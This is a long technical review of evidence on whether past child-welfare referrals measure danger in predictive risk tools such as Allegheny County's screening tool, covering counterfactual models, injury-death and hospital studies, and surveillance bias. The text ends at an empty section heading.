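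The choice of test can change which model looks better. In simulated data where the intervention removed 90% of the risk, 40% of cases would have had a bad outcome without it, but only 17% had one on record. The ordinary model looked better when tested against the recorded outcomes, although the counterfactual model estimated the risk without the intervention more accurately.

The same pattern appeared in more than 30,000 Allegheny calls, where the outcome was another referral within six months. The ordinary model looked better against recorded outcomes, but the doubly robust test favored the counterfactual model and showed that the ordinary one underestimated risk. Coston and colleagues then checked how both models ranked children whom the county later placed outside the home. Screening in the half of calls with the highest scores would have included 73% of these children under the counterfactual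 model and only about half under the ordinary one. Among investigated cases, the counterfactual model predicted placement with an AUC of 0.62 and the ordinary model with an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

This is good evidence that ignoring past decisions can badly distort a re-referral model, but weaker evidence that the counterfactual model measures danger. Coston and colleagues could not use placement as their target because it is not observed without an investigation. They used re-referral instead, with all the problems that had led the county to drop it. Checking the model against placement helps, but that check relies on the agency and the courts having judged risk well.

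The assumption about recorded facts is also untestable. It is more believable here than it would be for a model with only administrative history, because the data included the type of allegation and the screener's own ratings of risk and danger. But if a screener hears something alarming in a call that leads to an investigation and is never recorded, the investigated children were in more danger than screened-out children with the same record, and the counterfactual model will underestimate the investigated children's risk.

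A related problem arises when the deployed model can't use some of the facts that drove past decisions, even though the training data contain them. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) finds in a simulation that a model trained on untreated cases underestimates risk in this situation, with the largest errors for the people at highest risk. Methods that adjust for the missing facts reduce these errors but leave them large.

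Choosing at random which children to investigate would remove the need for the assumption, but an agency could hardly justify it for serious allegations. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in Colorado, instead randomly assigns the tool, so researchers can compare harm among children screened out with and without it. This comparison can test the tool's effect, but it can't show what would have happened to a particular child under the other decision.

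Developers who use a language model to write code now also have to check whether that code accounts for the effect of past decisions on outcomes. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risk in child welfare and two other fields. When the child-welfare prompt gave no hint about past decisions, none of the responses from the six older models dealt with the problem, and only 23% of those from the five newer models did. In 57% of the newer models' responses, the explanation acknowledged that past decisions affect outcomes, but the code didn't adequately address it. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of responses across the study handled the problem correctly. So a developer should write down the target before asking for code, and then check which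 referrals the code trains on.

### Learning from cases on which screeners agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues take a different approach to both the narrow target and the missing outcomes. They first train a model to predict screeners' decisions from the records, and select the referrals where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. They then check whether those predictions depend on only one or a few screeners, by calculating how much each prediction would change if a given screener's past cases were given slightly more weight in training. The final model learns to predict the screeners' decision where many of them appear to agree, and placement for all other referrals.

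This helps most with referrals that screeners almost always close, because the county has hardly any outcomes after investigation for them, and statistical reweighting can't make up for the missing data.

In a test on 46,544 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014, a model trained on placement alone failed to prioritize many cases in which investigators substantiated the allegation or the county offered services. The combined model gave more of these cases its highest scores and predicted placement about as well. This is fair evidence that placement is too narrow a target. But substantiation and services are also agency decisions, so the test can't show whether the combined model is better at finding children in danger or only closer to the agency's judgment of which children are in danger.

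The method also fails if screeners agree for a bad reason. In a simulation based on emergency-room records, De-Arteaga and colleagues assumed that every expert wrongly turned away all women. The combined model's AUC fell to 0.60, compared with 0.80 for a model trained only on the recorded outcome. They stress that they are not recommending the method for use in child welfare.

If screeners almost always investigate families with many past referrals, the method will treat that habit as expertise and label those families high-risk, whatever the investigations found. Past referrals would then help determine the outcome as well as predict it, as they did in the re-referral model.

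## Testing past referrals against harm recorded outside the agency

Placement, substantiation and new referrals are all partly products of the child-welfare system, so predicting them well doesn't prove that a model predicts harm to children. Death certificates and hospital records partly avoid this problem, because coroners and doctors write them for their own purposes. If past referrals measure danger, children with past referrals should die of injuries or arrive injured at a hospital more often than similar children without them.

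### Injury deaths in California

Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who later helped build the AFST, linked the birth records of 4.3 million children born in California between 1999 and 2006 to child-protection and death records in *Do “Accidents” Happen?* (Hornstein, 2010). Over 500,000 of the children had a referral, and 1,917 died of an injury before age five.

The order of events makes a simple comparison useless. Most children who die before five die in their first month, when few people have had a chance to report anything. In the raw figures, referred children died at less than half the rate of other children, as if a referral protected them. Hornstein therefore counted each child as unreferred until the day of the first referral and as referred from then on:

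$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,\exp\bigl(\beta_1\,\text{cps}(t) + \beta_2x_2 + \dots + \beta_{10}x_{10} + \beta_{11}x_{11}\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the rate of injury death at age $t$, and $\text{cps}(t)$ switches from 0 to 1 at the first referral. The $x$ terms are facts from the birth record: the child's sex, health, race and birth order, the mother's age and education, whether the record names a father, and whether Medi-Cal, California's insurance for low-income families, covered the birth. The hazard ratio $e^{\beta_1}$ is the injury death rate of referred children divided by that of unreferred children of the same age with the same birth facts.

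| Cause of death | Hazard ratio before adjustment | After adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 4.14 | 2.60 (2.28–2.98) |
| Unintentional injury | 3.02 | 2.02 (1.72–2.36) |
| Intentional injury | 10.42 | 5.86 (4.39–7.81) |

Referrals prompted by the death itself don't inflate these ratios. Another 591 children first entered the agency's records on or after the day of the fatal injury, and Hornstein did not count them as previously referred. Counting them would have raised the share of injury deaths with a referral from 21% to 51%.

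*Report of Maltreatment as a Risk Factor for Injury Death* (Putnam-Hornstein, 2011) provides good evidence that people who call hotlines notice something real. Its ratio for intentional deaths is a little less secure than the others, because a coroner who knows about an earlier referral may be readier to call a death intentional. The ratio for all injuries doesn't depend on that judgment.

Poverty is the obvious alternative explanation, since poor families live with more hazards and may also deal with more people who report. Hornstein's adjustment for it was crude: a yes-or-no measure, taken at birth, that was true of 44% of children. An invented example shows how much could be left over. If severe hardship triples the rate of injury death, and affects 40% of referred children but only 10% of unreferred children with the same birth facts, hardship alone produces a ratio of

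$$\frac{0.4 \times 3 + 0.6}{0.1 \times 3 + 0.9} = 1.5.$$

That would explain a good part of the California ratio of 2.60, but not all of it. *Childhood Maltreatment, Public Service System Contact, and Preventable Death in Young Adulthood* (Jonson-Reid, Drake and Kohl, 2017) compared low-income children who had been reported with similarly poor children who had not. The hazard ratio for injury death was 1.09 per six-month interval. This is much closer to 1, but it concerns deaths in young adulthood and uses a different unit, so it doesn't show that the California ratio would shrink as far.

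A referral count can predict injuries regardless of why the two go together, but the reason matters a lot for what the agency does next. If the count is partly a proxy for bad housing, the agency will send investigators to poor families over hazards that an investigation can't fix.

### Does an unproven referral carry information?

V2 counts referrals that nobody investigated, so it matters whether those referrals predict harm too. Segal, Doidge and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Child Maltreatment With Risk of Death During Childhood*, provide a second test. They took 1,635 children in South Australia who died between the ages of one month and 16 years, and matched each to five living children of the same age, sex and Aboriginal status. Both studies express risk relative to children with no agency contact, after adjustment:

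| Most serious contact | California: injury death before age 5 | South Australia: death from any cause before age 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Referral screened out | 2.49 (1.62–3.81) | 2.69 (2.05–3.54) |
| Investigated, not substantiated | 2.27 if unfounded, 2.05 if inconclusive | 3.16 (2.25–4.43) |
| Substantiated, never placed | 3.40 (2.87–4.03) | 2.93 (1.95–4.40) |
| Placed outside the home | 1.38 (0.87–2.19), substantiated cases only | 3.79 (2.46–5.85) |

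In both places, children whose referrals were all screened out died at about two and a half times the rate of children nobody had reported. This supports counting screened-out referrals in some form.

The California column has a flaw that probably makes the milder categories look too dangerous. Hornstein sorted children by the most severe finding they received before age five, and applied that label from their first referral onward. Only children who survive can later move into a more serious category, so some survivors move from the screened-out group into the substantiated and placed groups. This could also explain some of foster care's apparent protective effect. Segal and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the history of each child who died with the matched children's histories up to the same age, and in their data placed children had the highest death rate.

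The South Australian figures have a different weakness because they include deaths from disease. Disease caused 36% of deaths among children with agency contact and 38% among other children. Before adjustment, children with contact died at about four times the rate of other children, so they must also have died of disease at several times the rate. Neglect can make an illness worse, but some of this difference probably reflects poverty, or sick children seeing more professionals who make reports.

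Investigations may still provide useful information even though the figures for screened-out and unfounded referrals are similar. Screeners try to investigate the more worrying referrals, so investigated children may have started out in more danger, and an unfounded result may have correctly moved them down to the level of the screened-out group. A count of cleared investigations, which V2 lacks, is therefore still worth testing, though these studies give little reason to expect a large gain from it.

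Substantiation matters much more for intentional deaths. In California, children with a substantiated allegation who stayed home died of intentional injuries at 10.4 times the rate of unreported children, compared with about 2.7 times for unfounded and inconclusive allegations. The figure for screened-out referrals was 2.5, but there were so few deaths that the interval runs from 0.8 to 7.8. V2's only variables for founded allegations describe *other* children on the referral. Case openings and placements may provide some of the same information about the child being scored, but a developer should check.

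*Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* cites research in which unsubstantiated reports strongly predict later substantiated ones. This is weaker evidence that past referrals predict harm than outside records would provide, because the agency records both the earlier and the later reports.

### Comparing children who all have a referral

Both death studies compare referred children with children nobody reported, but every child the AFST scores has just been referred. The screener needs to know whether, of two children referred today, one with three earlier referrals is in more danger than one with none. Hornstein's model can't show this, because it includes only a child's first referral. It also leaves out referrals about siblings and adults, which V2 counts.

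The closest test of repeated referrals is a master's thesis on children already known to Georgia's agency. Zureick, in *Association of Allegation-Specific Risk Factors With Mortality From Injuries Among Children*, found that children with several allegations, the latest of them for physical abuse, had 3.52 times the risk of death of other referred children. The 95% interval runs from 0.75 to 16.58, so the data are compatible with a somewhat lower risk or a much higher one. The category also combines the number of allegations with their type, and type may account for most of the difference. *Risk of Fatal Injury in Young Children Following Abuse Allegations* (2013), which covers 514,232 referred children from the California cohort, found that the rate of intentional injury death was five times as high after an allegation of physical abuse as after one of neglect.

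There is good evidence that being referred at all predicts injury death. But a model that gives weight to every referral in the past year relies on the claim that each further referral adds to the danger, and the evidence for that is poor.

### What a count of deaths can't show

Public debate usually starts from the deaths. An earlier screened-out referral may be a strong warning of death, but a count of deaths can't establish that. A reader could easily conclude it from two sources on Kentucky, which screens out about half of its reports. Ladd (2026) writes in *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk* that dozens of children with earlier screened-out reports die or nearly die every year. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, a staff study that a legislative committee adopted in October 2026, lists the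 failure to link repeated reports among common critiques.

In a hypothetical state with a million children, 50,000 have an earlier screened-out referral, and 40 of those 50,000 die or nearly die in a year, a rate of 80 per 100,000. If 190 of the other 950,000 children also die or nearly die, their rate is 20 per 100,000, and the referral marks a fourfold risk. If 760 of them do, the headline number is still 40, but the two rates are equal and the referral has no predictive value.

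Case reviews have the same limitation. *Dataset on psychosocial risk factors* describes a review of 20 Kentucky children, of whom ten died of abuse and ten nearly died, meaning a physician certified their condition as serious or critical. A review like this can identify risk factors the cases share, but it can't show how many families with the same factors never seriously hurt a child.

California has the missing denominators. These figures, which follow from Hornstein's rates for the children born from 1999 to 2002, are for every 100,000 births:

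| | Referred before age five | Never referred | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 13,900 | 86,100 | 100,000 |
| Injury deaths before age five | 11.3 | 40.5 | 51.8 |
| Share who died of an injury | 0.081% | 0.047% | 0.052% |

Looking back from the deaths, 22% of the children had an earlier referral. Looking forward from the referrals, about one child in 1,230 died of an injury. Bayes' rule connects the two:

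$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{referral}) = \frac{P(\text{referral} \mid \text{death})\,P(\text{death})}{P(\text{referral})} = \frac{0.218 \times 0.000518}{0.139} \approx 0.0008$$

The first figure is large and the second is tiny because injury deaths are so rare. (The raw ratio in the table, 1.7, is lower than the hazard ratio of 4.14 because the table ignores when the referral came. Many referred children spent most of their first five years unreferred, and had to survive those years to be referred later.)

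An agency that treated any referral as a warning of death would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time, and would still miss nearly four in five injury deaths. Listing children who died after a referral therefore doesn't justify giving weight to past referrals. Investigations may still be justified, since they are also meant to prevent nonfatal harm.

### Hospital injuries and the Allegheny score

Hospital visits are much more common than deaths, so they allow a more precise test. Allegheny's developers used them to check the whole score, of which past referrals are only one part.

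For V1, researchers matched referral records to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. About a quarter of the 64,371 referred children had visited the hospital at least once. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 3.1% of children who scored 20 had a visit for physical assault, compared with 0.2% of those who scored 1, a ratio of 17. For accidental falls, the ratio was only 1.4. A score that tracks danger from other people should show roughly this pattern.

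The timing of the scores weakens the result, because the developers used the highest score a child ever received, even if it came after the injury. A child with ten referrals had ten chances to score 20, and the doctor who treated the assault may have made one of those referrals. But timing can't explain the whole result, because when the developers looked only at scores from the two years before a visit, the average was still 15.0 for children injured in an assault and 12.0 for children injured in a fall.

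For V2, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared referrals that met the high-risk protocol with all other referrals, and counted hospital visits that came afterward. They report odds ratios:

| Group | Any injury | Abusive injury | Suicide or self-harm | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 1.73 (1.67–1.80) | 1.46 (1.34–1.59) | 1.71 (1.48–1.97) | 1.23 (0.95–1.61) |
| Black children | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.30 (1.05–1.60) | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) |
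| Non-Black children | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) | 2.23 (1.83–2.72) | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) |

An odds ratio of 1.73 means that if 10% of the other children had a later injury visit, about 16% of the high-risk children would. The association is clear but moderate, though it looks larger at the extremes of the score range. In an analysis of 47,305 referred children, 2.0% of those in the top 5% of scores had a hospital visit for an abuse injury, compared with 0.2% of those in the bottom half.

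The intervals for V2 may be too narrow. The 82,211 records describe 46,507 children, so a child with many referrals is counted many times, and it is unclear whether the developers adjusted for this.

The ratio for abusive injury is also lower than the ratio for injuries in general, which is odd. If the score mainly identified children in danger from their caregivers, the ratio for abusive injury would be expected to be higher. Doctors miss some abuse, which may explain part of the gap. But high scorers may also go to this hospital more often for many reasons, and the developers included cancer to test for that.

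### The cancer placebo

Cancer visits can serve as a control because maltreatment doesn't cause childhood cancer. If high-scoring children have more of these visits than other children, something other than maltreatment must link the score to the hospital's records, such as how often families use that hospital or how easily their records match.

Vaithianathan and colleagues saw no strong correlation and concluded that the tool identifies "children at risk of abuse-related injuries only." This conclusion is too strong, because the overall confidence interval reaches 1.61 and the test could easily have missed a sizeable association. It did find one for non-Black children, whose odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly higher than their odds ratio for abusive injury.

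This complicates the racial comparison. At face value, a high score is less strongly associated with later injury for Black children (1.41) than for non-Black children (1.89). One possible reason is that Black families collect more referrals and other county records for reasons unrelated to danger, which would make a high score a less reliable sign of danger for them. But the non-Black figure may be inflated by whatever produced the cancer result. Dividing each group's injury ratio by its cancer ratio, a very rough correction, gives about 1.6 for Black children and 1.1 for non-Black children, which reverses the order. The cancer intervals are far too wide to trust those numbers, but the reversal does show that this table can't settle which group the score works better for.

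A buyer who wants to repeat the test should use several placebo conditions that are more common than cancer and publish the results for each group. Appendicitis might be a reasonable choice.

### How independent the hospital is

Hospital records are only partly independent of the system they are used to check. *Physical abuse of young children reported by medical professionals* counts 413,090 investigations between 2014 and 2023 into physical abuse of American children under five that began with a medical professional's report. When an injury visit leads to a referral, the hospital's data and the agency's data both come from that visit. Counting only visits after the scored referral helps, but an earlier visit may have produced the referral history that raised the score, and children who have been to a hospital once may simply be more likely to go back.

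Diagnoses of abuse also depend on judgment. HealthDay's *Black Children Suspected of Experiencing Child Abuse at Higher Rates* (2024) covers research in which doctors suspected abuse more often in Black children admitted after traumatic injuries, even after statistical adjustment. *A Systematic Review of Pediatric Abusive Head Trauma* summarizes a study from Washington in which an earlier referral was associated with four times the hazard of hospitalization for abusive head trauma, but a doctor who knows about the referral may be quicker to make that diagnosis. Injury from any cause is the safer outcome to test against, although it includes many ordinary accidents.

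### From the score to the referral count

Even a perfect test of the AFST against hospital injury records would not validate its use of past referrals, because the score also draws on jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records. The whole score could still correlate with injuries if those other records predicted them and the referral counts added only noise.

A model from New Zealand shows that such testing is practical. *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* describes a model trained on children born in 2010 and applied to those born in 2011. Scores assigned at birth identified the children most likely to be hospitalized or die by age three, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018). Newborns have almost no referral history of their own, so a score can predict such harm without it, although the parents' records may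 have contributed.

Allegheny's data could isolate the contribution of referrals. The county would refit the model without any referral counts, call the resulting log-odds $s$, and then estimate

$$\log\frac{P(\text{injury})}{1 - P(\text{injury})} = a + b\,s + c\,r,$$

where $r$ is the number of earlier referrals. If $c$ is clearly above zero, then among children who look alike on everything else, those with more referrals are injured more often. Running the same equation with a placebo condition in place of injury would show how much of $c$ comes from hospital use. The county could also split $r$ into screened-out, cleared and substantiated referrals and see which of them predict injuries.

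The closest result so far is that V1's re-referral score added nothing to the placement score in predicting injuries. But the placement score already included some past referrals, so the comparison can't show what they contributed.

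## Testing whether contact with the agency produces more referrals

Families with one referral are more likely than other families to get another. They may differ from other families in some lasting way, such as a parent's addiction or a watchful neighbor. Or the first referral may have changed something, for example by bringing in a caseworker who later makes a report. Statisticians call the first explanation unobserved heterogeneity and the second state dependence. A simple model contains both:

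$$\log\frac{P(R_{it}=1)}{1-P(R_{it}=1)} = \alpha_i + \gamma R_{i,t-1}$$

Here $R_{it}$ is 1 if family $i$ has a referral in year $t$, $\alpha_i$ is the family's lasting tendency to attract referrals, and $\gamma$ is the effect of a referral the year before. If $\gamma$ is zero, past referrals predict new ones only because they reflect $\alpha_i$. Even then, past referrals may not measure danger, since $\alpha_i$ also includes the effect of a watchful neighbor.

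The two explanations can produce the same records. In a hypothetical County A, half the families have a 10% chance of a referral every year and the other half have a 50% chance, and a referral does not change a family's later chances. In County B, every family starts with a 30% chance, which rises to 43% in the year after a referral and falls to 24% in the year after none. County A's records would show the same overall rates.

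| Share of families with a referral | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Year 2, after a referral in year 1 | 43% | 43% |
| Year 2, after none in year 1 | 24% | 24% |
| Year 3, after a referral in year 1 only | 39% | 24% |
| Year 3, after a referral in year 2 only | 39% | 43% |

It takes three years of data to distinguish the counties, because the timing of the earlier referral matters only in County B. This works only if the danger in each family stays constant. A parent who relapses may attract referrals for a year and then recover, so recent referrals would predict better than old ones even if $\gamma$ were zero. A convincing test needs families whose contact with the agency depended partly on chance.

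### How contact could add referrals

Contact with the agency could most directly produce more referrals through the service workers it brings in, such as therapists or parenting instructors, who must by law report suspected maltreatment. Fong, a sociologist who studied child-maltreatment investigations, argues that systems meant to help families also expose their home life to the state, because the same contact can lead to support or to coercion.

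Investigators also tell other people about the case. *Differential Response in Illinois* (Fuller, Nieto and Zhang, 2013) reports an average of 0.87 in-person contacts per case with outsiders such as schools and hospitals, in a sample of 200 Illinois investigations. So the teacher in Palmer and colleagues' argument, who can't look up a doctor's report, may still learn of the case when an investigator comes to the school.

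Relatives and ex-partners may learn that a call brings an investigator and call again, especially in custody disputes, but none of the studies below measures this separately. Parents may also call for help themselves. In a Colorado trial that Fuller, Ellis and Murphy (2014) describe, parents who received a less adversarial assessment had 1.7 times the odds of being willing to call the agency in future, compared with parents who were investigated.

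Contact can also reduce referrals, so $\gamma$ could be negative. Services may make the child safer, and frightened parents may avoid doctors and counselors. *The Effect of VoorZorg, the Dutch Nurse-Family Partnership, on Child Maltreatment* also describes what it calls "liberal bias", in which professionals hold back a report because the family is already getting help or because they don't want to damage their relationship with the mother.

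A referral that comes from closer scrutiny may still be accurate, as when a caseworker sees a bruise and reports it. But an equally dangerous family with no caseworker has fewer past referrals, so a predictive risk model gives it a lower score.

### Estimates from who made the report

Much of the argument about surveillance comes from research on home visiting, in which nurses or other workers regularly visit new parents. Some programs seemed to improve parenting without reducing official reports, and surveillance was a convenient explanation. A 2005 review by Bilukha and colleagues suggested that researchers could add 50% to the comparison group's rate to correct for it. But *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment* (Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim, 2017) points out that this figure rested on two small trials. In one, five of 67 visited cases and one of 44 comparison cases had a report, and the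 home visitor's concerns had prompted three of the five.

In *Impact of Intervention Surveillance Bias on Analysis of Child Welfare Report Outcomes*, Chaffin and Bard (2006) followed 2,618 participants in family-support, parenting and family-preservation programs for three years, then recalculated the results without the cases that only program staff had reported. The share with a new report fell by 1.4 percentage points, from about 27% to 26%, so staff reports had added about 6% to the number of re-reported cases. Their second study compared 9,514 participants in a nurse-visiting program with 9,507 matched non-participants and attributed at most 6% of the program group's reports to surveillance. The effect was larger while families were receiving services that increased their contact with providers.

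Drake and colleagues applied similar reasoning to federal data on 825,763 children in 44 states. The data include only referrals that the agency screened in, which are called "reports." Each child was first reported before age seven, and the study followed them for three years. They looked for children whose later reports all came from mental-health or social-service workers. After three years, these children made up 8.2% of those with a new report. If surveillance by such workers had increased the number of re-reported children by half, their share would have been at least a third.

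This is a strong argument against very large effects through service workers. To estimate the size of the effect, Drake and colleagues compared 162,443 children whose families received services after the first report with 505,191 whose families did not, in 35 states with usable data on services.

| | Received services | No services |
|---|---|---|
| New report within 3 months | 9.86% | 7.31% |
| Of these children, reported only by service workers | 16.22% | 12.42% |
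| New report within 3 years | 37.55% | 29.81% |
| Of these children, reported only by service workers | 9.04% | 7.37% |
| Of these children, reported only by professionals of any kind | 39.64% | 39.61% |

They then asked how many served children would have had a new report if the share reported only by service workers had been as low as in the unserved group. With $u_1$ for that share among served children and $u_0$ for the share among unserved children, the implied increase from surveillance is

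$$\frac{1-u_0}{1-u_1}-1 = \frac{1-0.1242}{1-0.1622}-1 \approx 4.54\%$$

at three months. The same calculation gives 1.84% at three years. Drake and colleagues conclude that surveillance bias exists "but at a trivial level."

### What the reporter method can miss

The formula assumes that surveillance adds reports only from service workers. Suppose that without agency contact, 100 children would have new reports, eight of them reported only by service workers. If contact raises reports from every type of reporter by a quarter, 125 children will have new reports, ten of them reported only by service workers. The share is 8% in both cases, so the formula gives an effect of zero.

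The actual gap between the groups is about that size. Served children were 26% more likely to have a new report within three years, a difference of 7.7 percentage points, and the formula attributes only 0.7 of those points to surveillance. Drake and colleagues think the rest is probably due to severity, because agencies give services to families in more serious trouble. Severity may well explain most of it, but they don't adjust for severity, and the data would look much the same if contact had made teachers, relatives and service workers all more willing to call. The groups had nearly identical shares reported only by professionals, which is evidence against a surveillance effect confined to professionals, but not against one that also includes relatives and neighbors.

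The method also counts children, whereas V2 of the AFST counts referrals. If a therapist and a neighbor both report a child, Drake and colleagues exclude the therapist's report from the surveillance effect, because the neighbor would have brought the child to the agency's attention anyway. That makes sense for measuring whether a child has any new report, but in V2 the therapist's call adds another referral to the count.

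This definition also makes the effect appear to fade faster. Over time, other people also report more of the children whom a service worker has reported, and those children drop out of the "only" group. Among served children, the share with *any* new report from a service worker rose from 18.9% at three months to 22.1% at three years. Using the "any" shares in the formula gives an increase of 6.0% at three months and 4.8% at three years. These figures overstate the number of newly reported children, since others would have reported some of them anyway, but they suggest that the extra reports continue for longer than the published estimates imply.

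A smaller set of data from one Midwestern metropolitan area suggests a larger effect, though Drake and colleagues describe its results as "similar or weaker". Their formula gives about 6% for poor children whose families received case management and 14% for children who weren't poor, each compared with children who had an unsubstantiated report and no services. The 14% figure is based on only 22 children whom service workers alone had reported, so it could easily be far off. Also, only 11 of the 4,336 re-reported children in these data had all their new reports from service workers during the agency's own services, which is hard to reconcile with a large effect from workers reporting the families they are serving.

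The timing of new referrals also limits how many can be attributed to service workers. In California, Palmer and colleagues found a median of 18 months between the end of the first investigation or placement and the next referral. Most short-term services would probably have ended by then.

*Estimating Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment Reporting During Home Visiting Program Involvement* (Holland, Esserman and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence for a bigger effect. Holland and colleagues compared 4,015 families in Connecticut's home-visiting program with 15,870 similar families. If home visits bring extra scrutiny, reports about visited families should fall relative to reports about the other families when the visits stop. They used the change between the last six months of the program and the following six months to estimate that surveillance produced 25.6% of the investigated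 reports about visited families. But when they reviewed the reports on 194 families, they found that only 10% came directly from home visitors.

If both numbers are right, counting only the visitors' own reports would miss more than half of the effect. But the 25.6% estimate depends on why families left the program. If a crisis led to a report and also caused the family to drop out, reports would peak just before the exit and then fall, even without surveillance. The estimate could instead be too low if families got into more trouble after losing a helpful visitor. Home visiting also differs from an investigation, so neither this estimate nor Chaffin and Bard's 6% applies directly to families reported to a child-protection hotline.

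Drake and colleagues compared families who received services with families who didn't. Every child in the study had already had a screened-in report, so there was no group without agency contact. If an investigation itself leads to more referrals, that effect could be present in both groups and cancel out in the comparison.

The same is true of screeners' reactions to a family's record. Screeners who see an earlier report may be readier to accept the next one, whoever makes it. That would add screened-in reports in both groups without changing the mix of reporters. An agency can even require this kind of reaction, as Allegheny did with its former fourth-referral rule. An agency could test for it by giving screeners the same invented referral, randomly choosing whether to include a history of earlier reports, and comparing how often they accept it.

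### Parents who had records as children

Widom, Czaja and DuMont (2015), in *Intergenerational transmission of child abuse and neglect*, looked for surveillance over a much longer period. They compared adults whom courts had found to be maltreated as children with matched adults who had no such history. The first group had 2.53 times the odds of being reported for maltreating their own children. They also had 1.83 times the odds of admitting to neglect, but they did not admit to more physical or sexual abuse. Widom and colleagues suggested that agencies may watch families with a history more closely.

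The comparison is useful because the second measure doesn't depend on anyone calling a hotline. But parents have good reason not to admit abuse, and if those with childhood records are more afraid of the agency and hide more, official reports could be the more accurate measure. Drake and colleagues object that people may misremember, and that childhood maltreatment can lead to mental illness or crime, which may prompt reports even without lasting surveillance. They also find the mechanism unclear, since an agency "does not generate reports to itself."

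Researchers tested whether contact with the agency leads to more referrals in a sample of 781 young mothers. Of those with no childhood record, 9.6% had a report for maltreating their own children, compared with 14.4% of those with a record but no services, and between 16% and 23% of those who had received services. The share of these reports that came from professionals did not differ significantly between groups, which the researchers count as evidence against surveillance. But the test involved only about 120 reported mothers, and another result points the other way. Mental-health and social-service workers made roughly 10% of the reports about mothers who had never received services as children, and 22% to 31% of those about mothers who had. Services may have left these mothers more exposed to reporters, or the mothers may have needed more help as adults.

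### Trials that changed the type of contact

Some states send lower-risk families a non-investigative assessment, which offers services and makes no finding on whether maltreatment occurred. Several trials have assigned families to an assessment or an investigation at random, which removes the problem of severity. Children and Family Research Center (2014) lists such trials in Minnesota, Ohio, New York, Illinois and Colorado. Three of them reported these results:

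| Trial | Families (assessment / investigation) | New referral after assessment | New referral after investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 3,194 / 1,802 | 44% | 45% |
| Ohio | 1,202 / 2,013 | 37% | 36% |
| Illinois, within 18 months of case closure | 3,019 / 4,483 | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The differences in Colorado and Ohio were not statistically significant. In Ohio the two approaches overlapped in practice, so the null result there is less informative than it looks.

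In the Illinois trial, families assigned to an assessment were more likely than investigated families to have a new report, and also more likely to have a substantiated one (6.1% against 4.7%). In a sample of cases, families who received assessment services had an average of 8.2 in-person visits, compared with 2.4 for investigated families. The timing of the new reports suggests that surveillance during these extra visits didn't cause the difference. The trial counted new reports only after the case had closed, and the two groups had similar risks for the first few months before diverging. If the visits had caused the difference, it should have been largest early on. Investigation may instead have reduced new reports by deterring maltreatment or by getting more families into longer-term services, which investigated families were more likely to receive after the first case closed.

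In the assessment group, families who refused services after the first meeting had about the same risk of a new report as investigated families, while those who completed services had a higher risk. Surveillance could explain the higher risk, but so could differences between the families, since they chose whether to accept help and those who accepted may have had more problems. The trial also covered only about 8% of screened-in reports and excluded families with an earlier substantiated report, who are among those whose referral history matters most.

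Keo (2023), in *Reforming Child Protection Services*, reached a different result with data on 15.7 million reports. Keo compared states before and after they introduced non-investigative tracks with states that hadn't yet done so or never did. The chance of a new report within three years fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. This evidence is broader than a single trial but less secure, because a state that reforms its response may also change which referrals it screens in, and the data include only screened-in referrals.

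All of this research compares one kind of contact with another. If every visit from the agency raised later referrals by the same amount, the trials would find no difference.

### Investigation compared with no investigation

How investigating a family, compared with not investigating, affects later referrals remains poorly measured, and observational comparisons don't settle the question. *Is child protective services effective?* found no significant difference in later substantiated investigations between families of comparable risk whom workers had recommended for different services. But that result concerns services rather than investigation itself, and a non-significant difference doesn't rule out a modest effect.

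A better design would use the fact that some screeners are stricter than others. Suppose a hotline sends calls to whichever screener is free, and the strict ones investigate 60% of referrals while the lenient ones investigate 40%. If 50% of the strict screeners' families and 48% of the lenient screeners' families later have another referral, the estimated effect is

$$\frac{0.50-0.48}{0.60-0.40} = 0.10,$$

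so an investigation raises the chance of another referral by 10 percentage points. The estimate applies to borderline families, whose treatment depends on which screener answers. It also requires that screeners affect later referrals only through the decision to investigate, and that any referral a lenient screener would investigate, a strict one would investigate too.

Researchers have used this kind of chance assignment in child protection, but mostly to study foster care. Doyle (2007) used the rotation of investigators in Illinois and found that children in borderline cases tended to do better later in life if they stayed at home. Gross and Baron (2021), in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, used a similar design in Michigan and found that foster care improved children's safety and schooling. A 2023 study by Baron and colleagues, listed in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (*Race*,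 2024), used chance assignment of hotline screeners to study race and placement. The design is therefore feasible at the hotline, and a similar study could measure later referrals.

*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025), the most relevant recent work, compares children just above and just below a threshold at which the agency investigates by default. These children should be nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold can be attributed to the investigation. In the two months after the referral, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive medical care, and investigations made it more likely that a parent went to jail. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey attribute the health gains to the investigation itself, not to removal or jail.

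These effects could raise or lower the number of later referrals. People should have less reason to call if children are safer, but more medical appointments mean more contact with doctors, who must report suspected maltreatment. The AFST uses jail records, so the jail finding suggests that an investigation could raise a family's next score even if nobody calls the hotline again.

Allegheny could run the same comparison at the cut-off for its high-risk protocol, with later referrals as the outcome and separate counts for each type of reporter and for screened-out referrals. It should also track hospital injuries. If children just above the cut-off had more later referrals than those just below it but no more hospital injuries, closer scrutiny would be the most likely explanation. If they had fewer of both, the investigations would probably be protecting children, and the lower referral count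 would reflect that.

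## How one investigation can raise the next score

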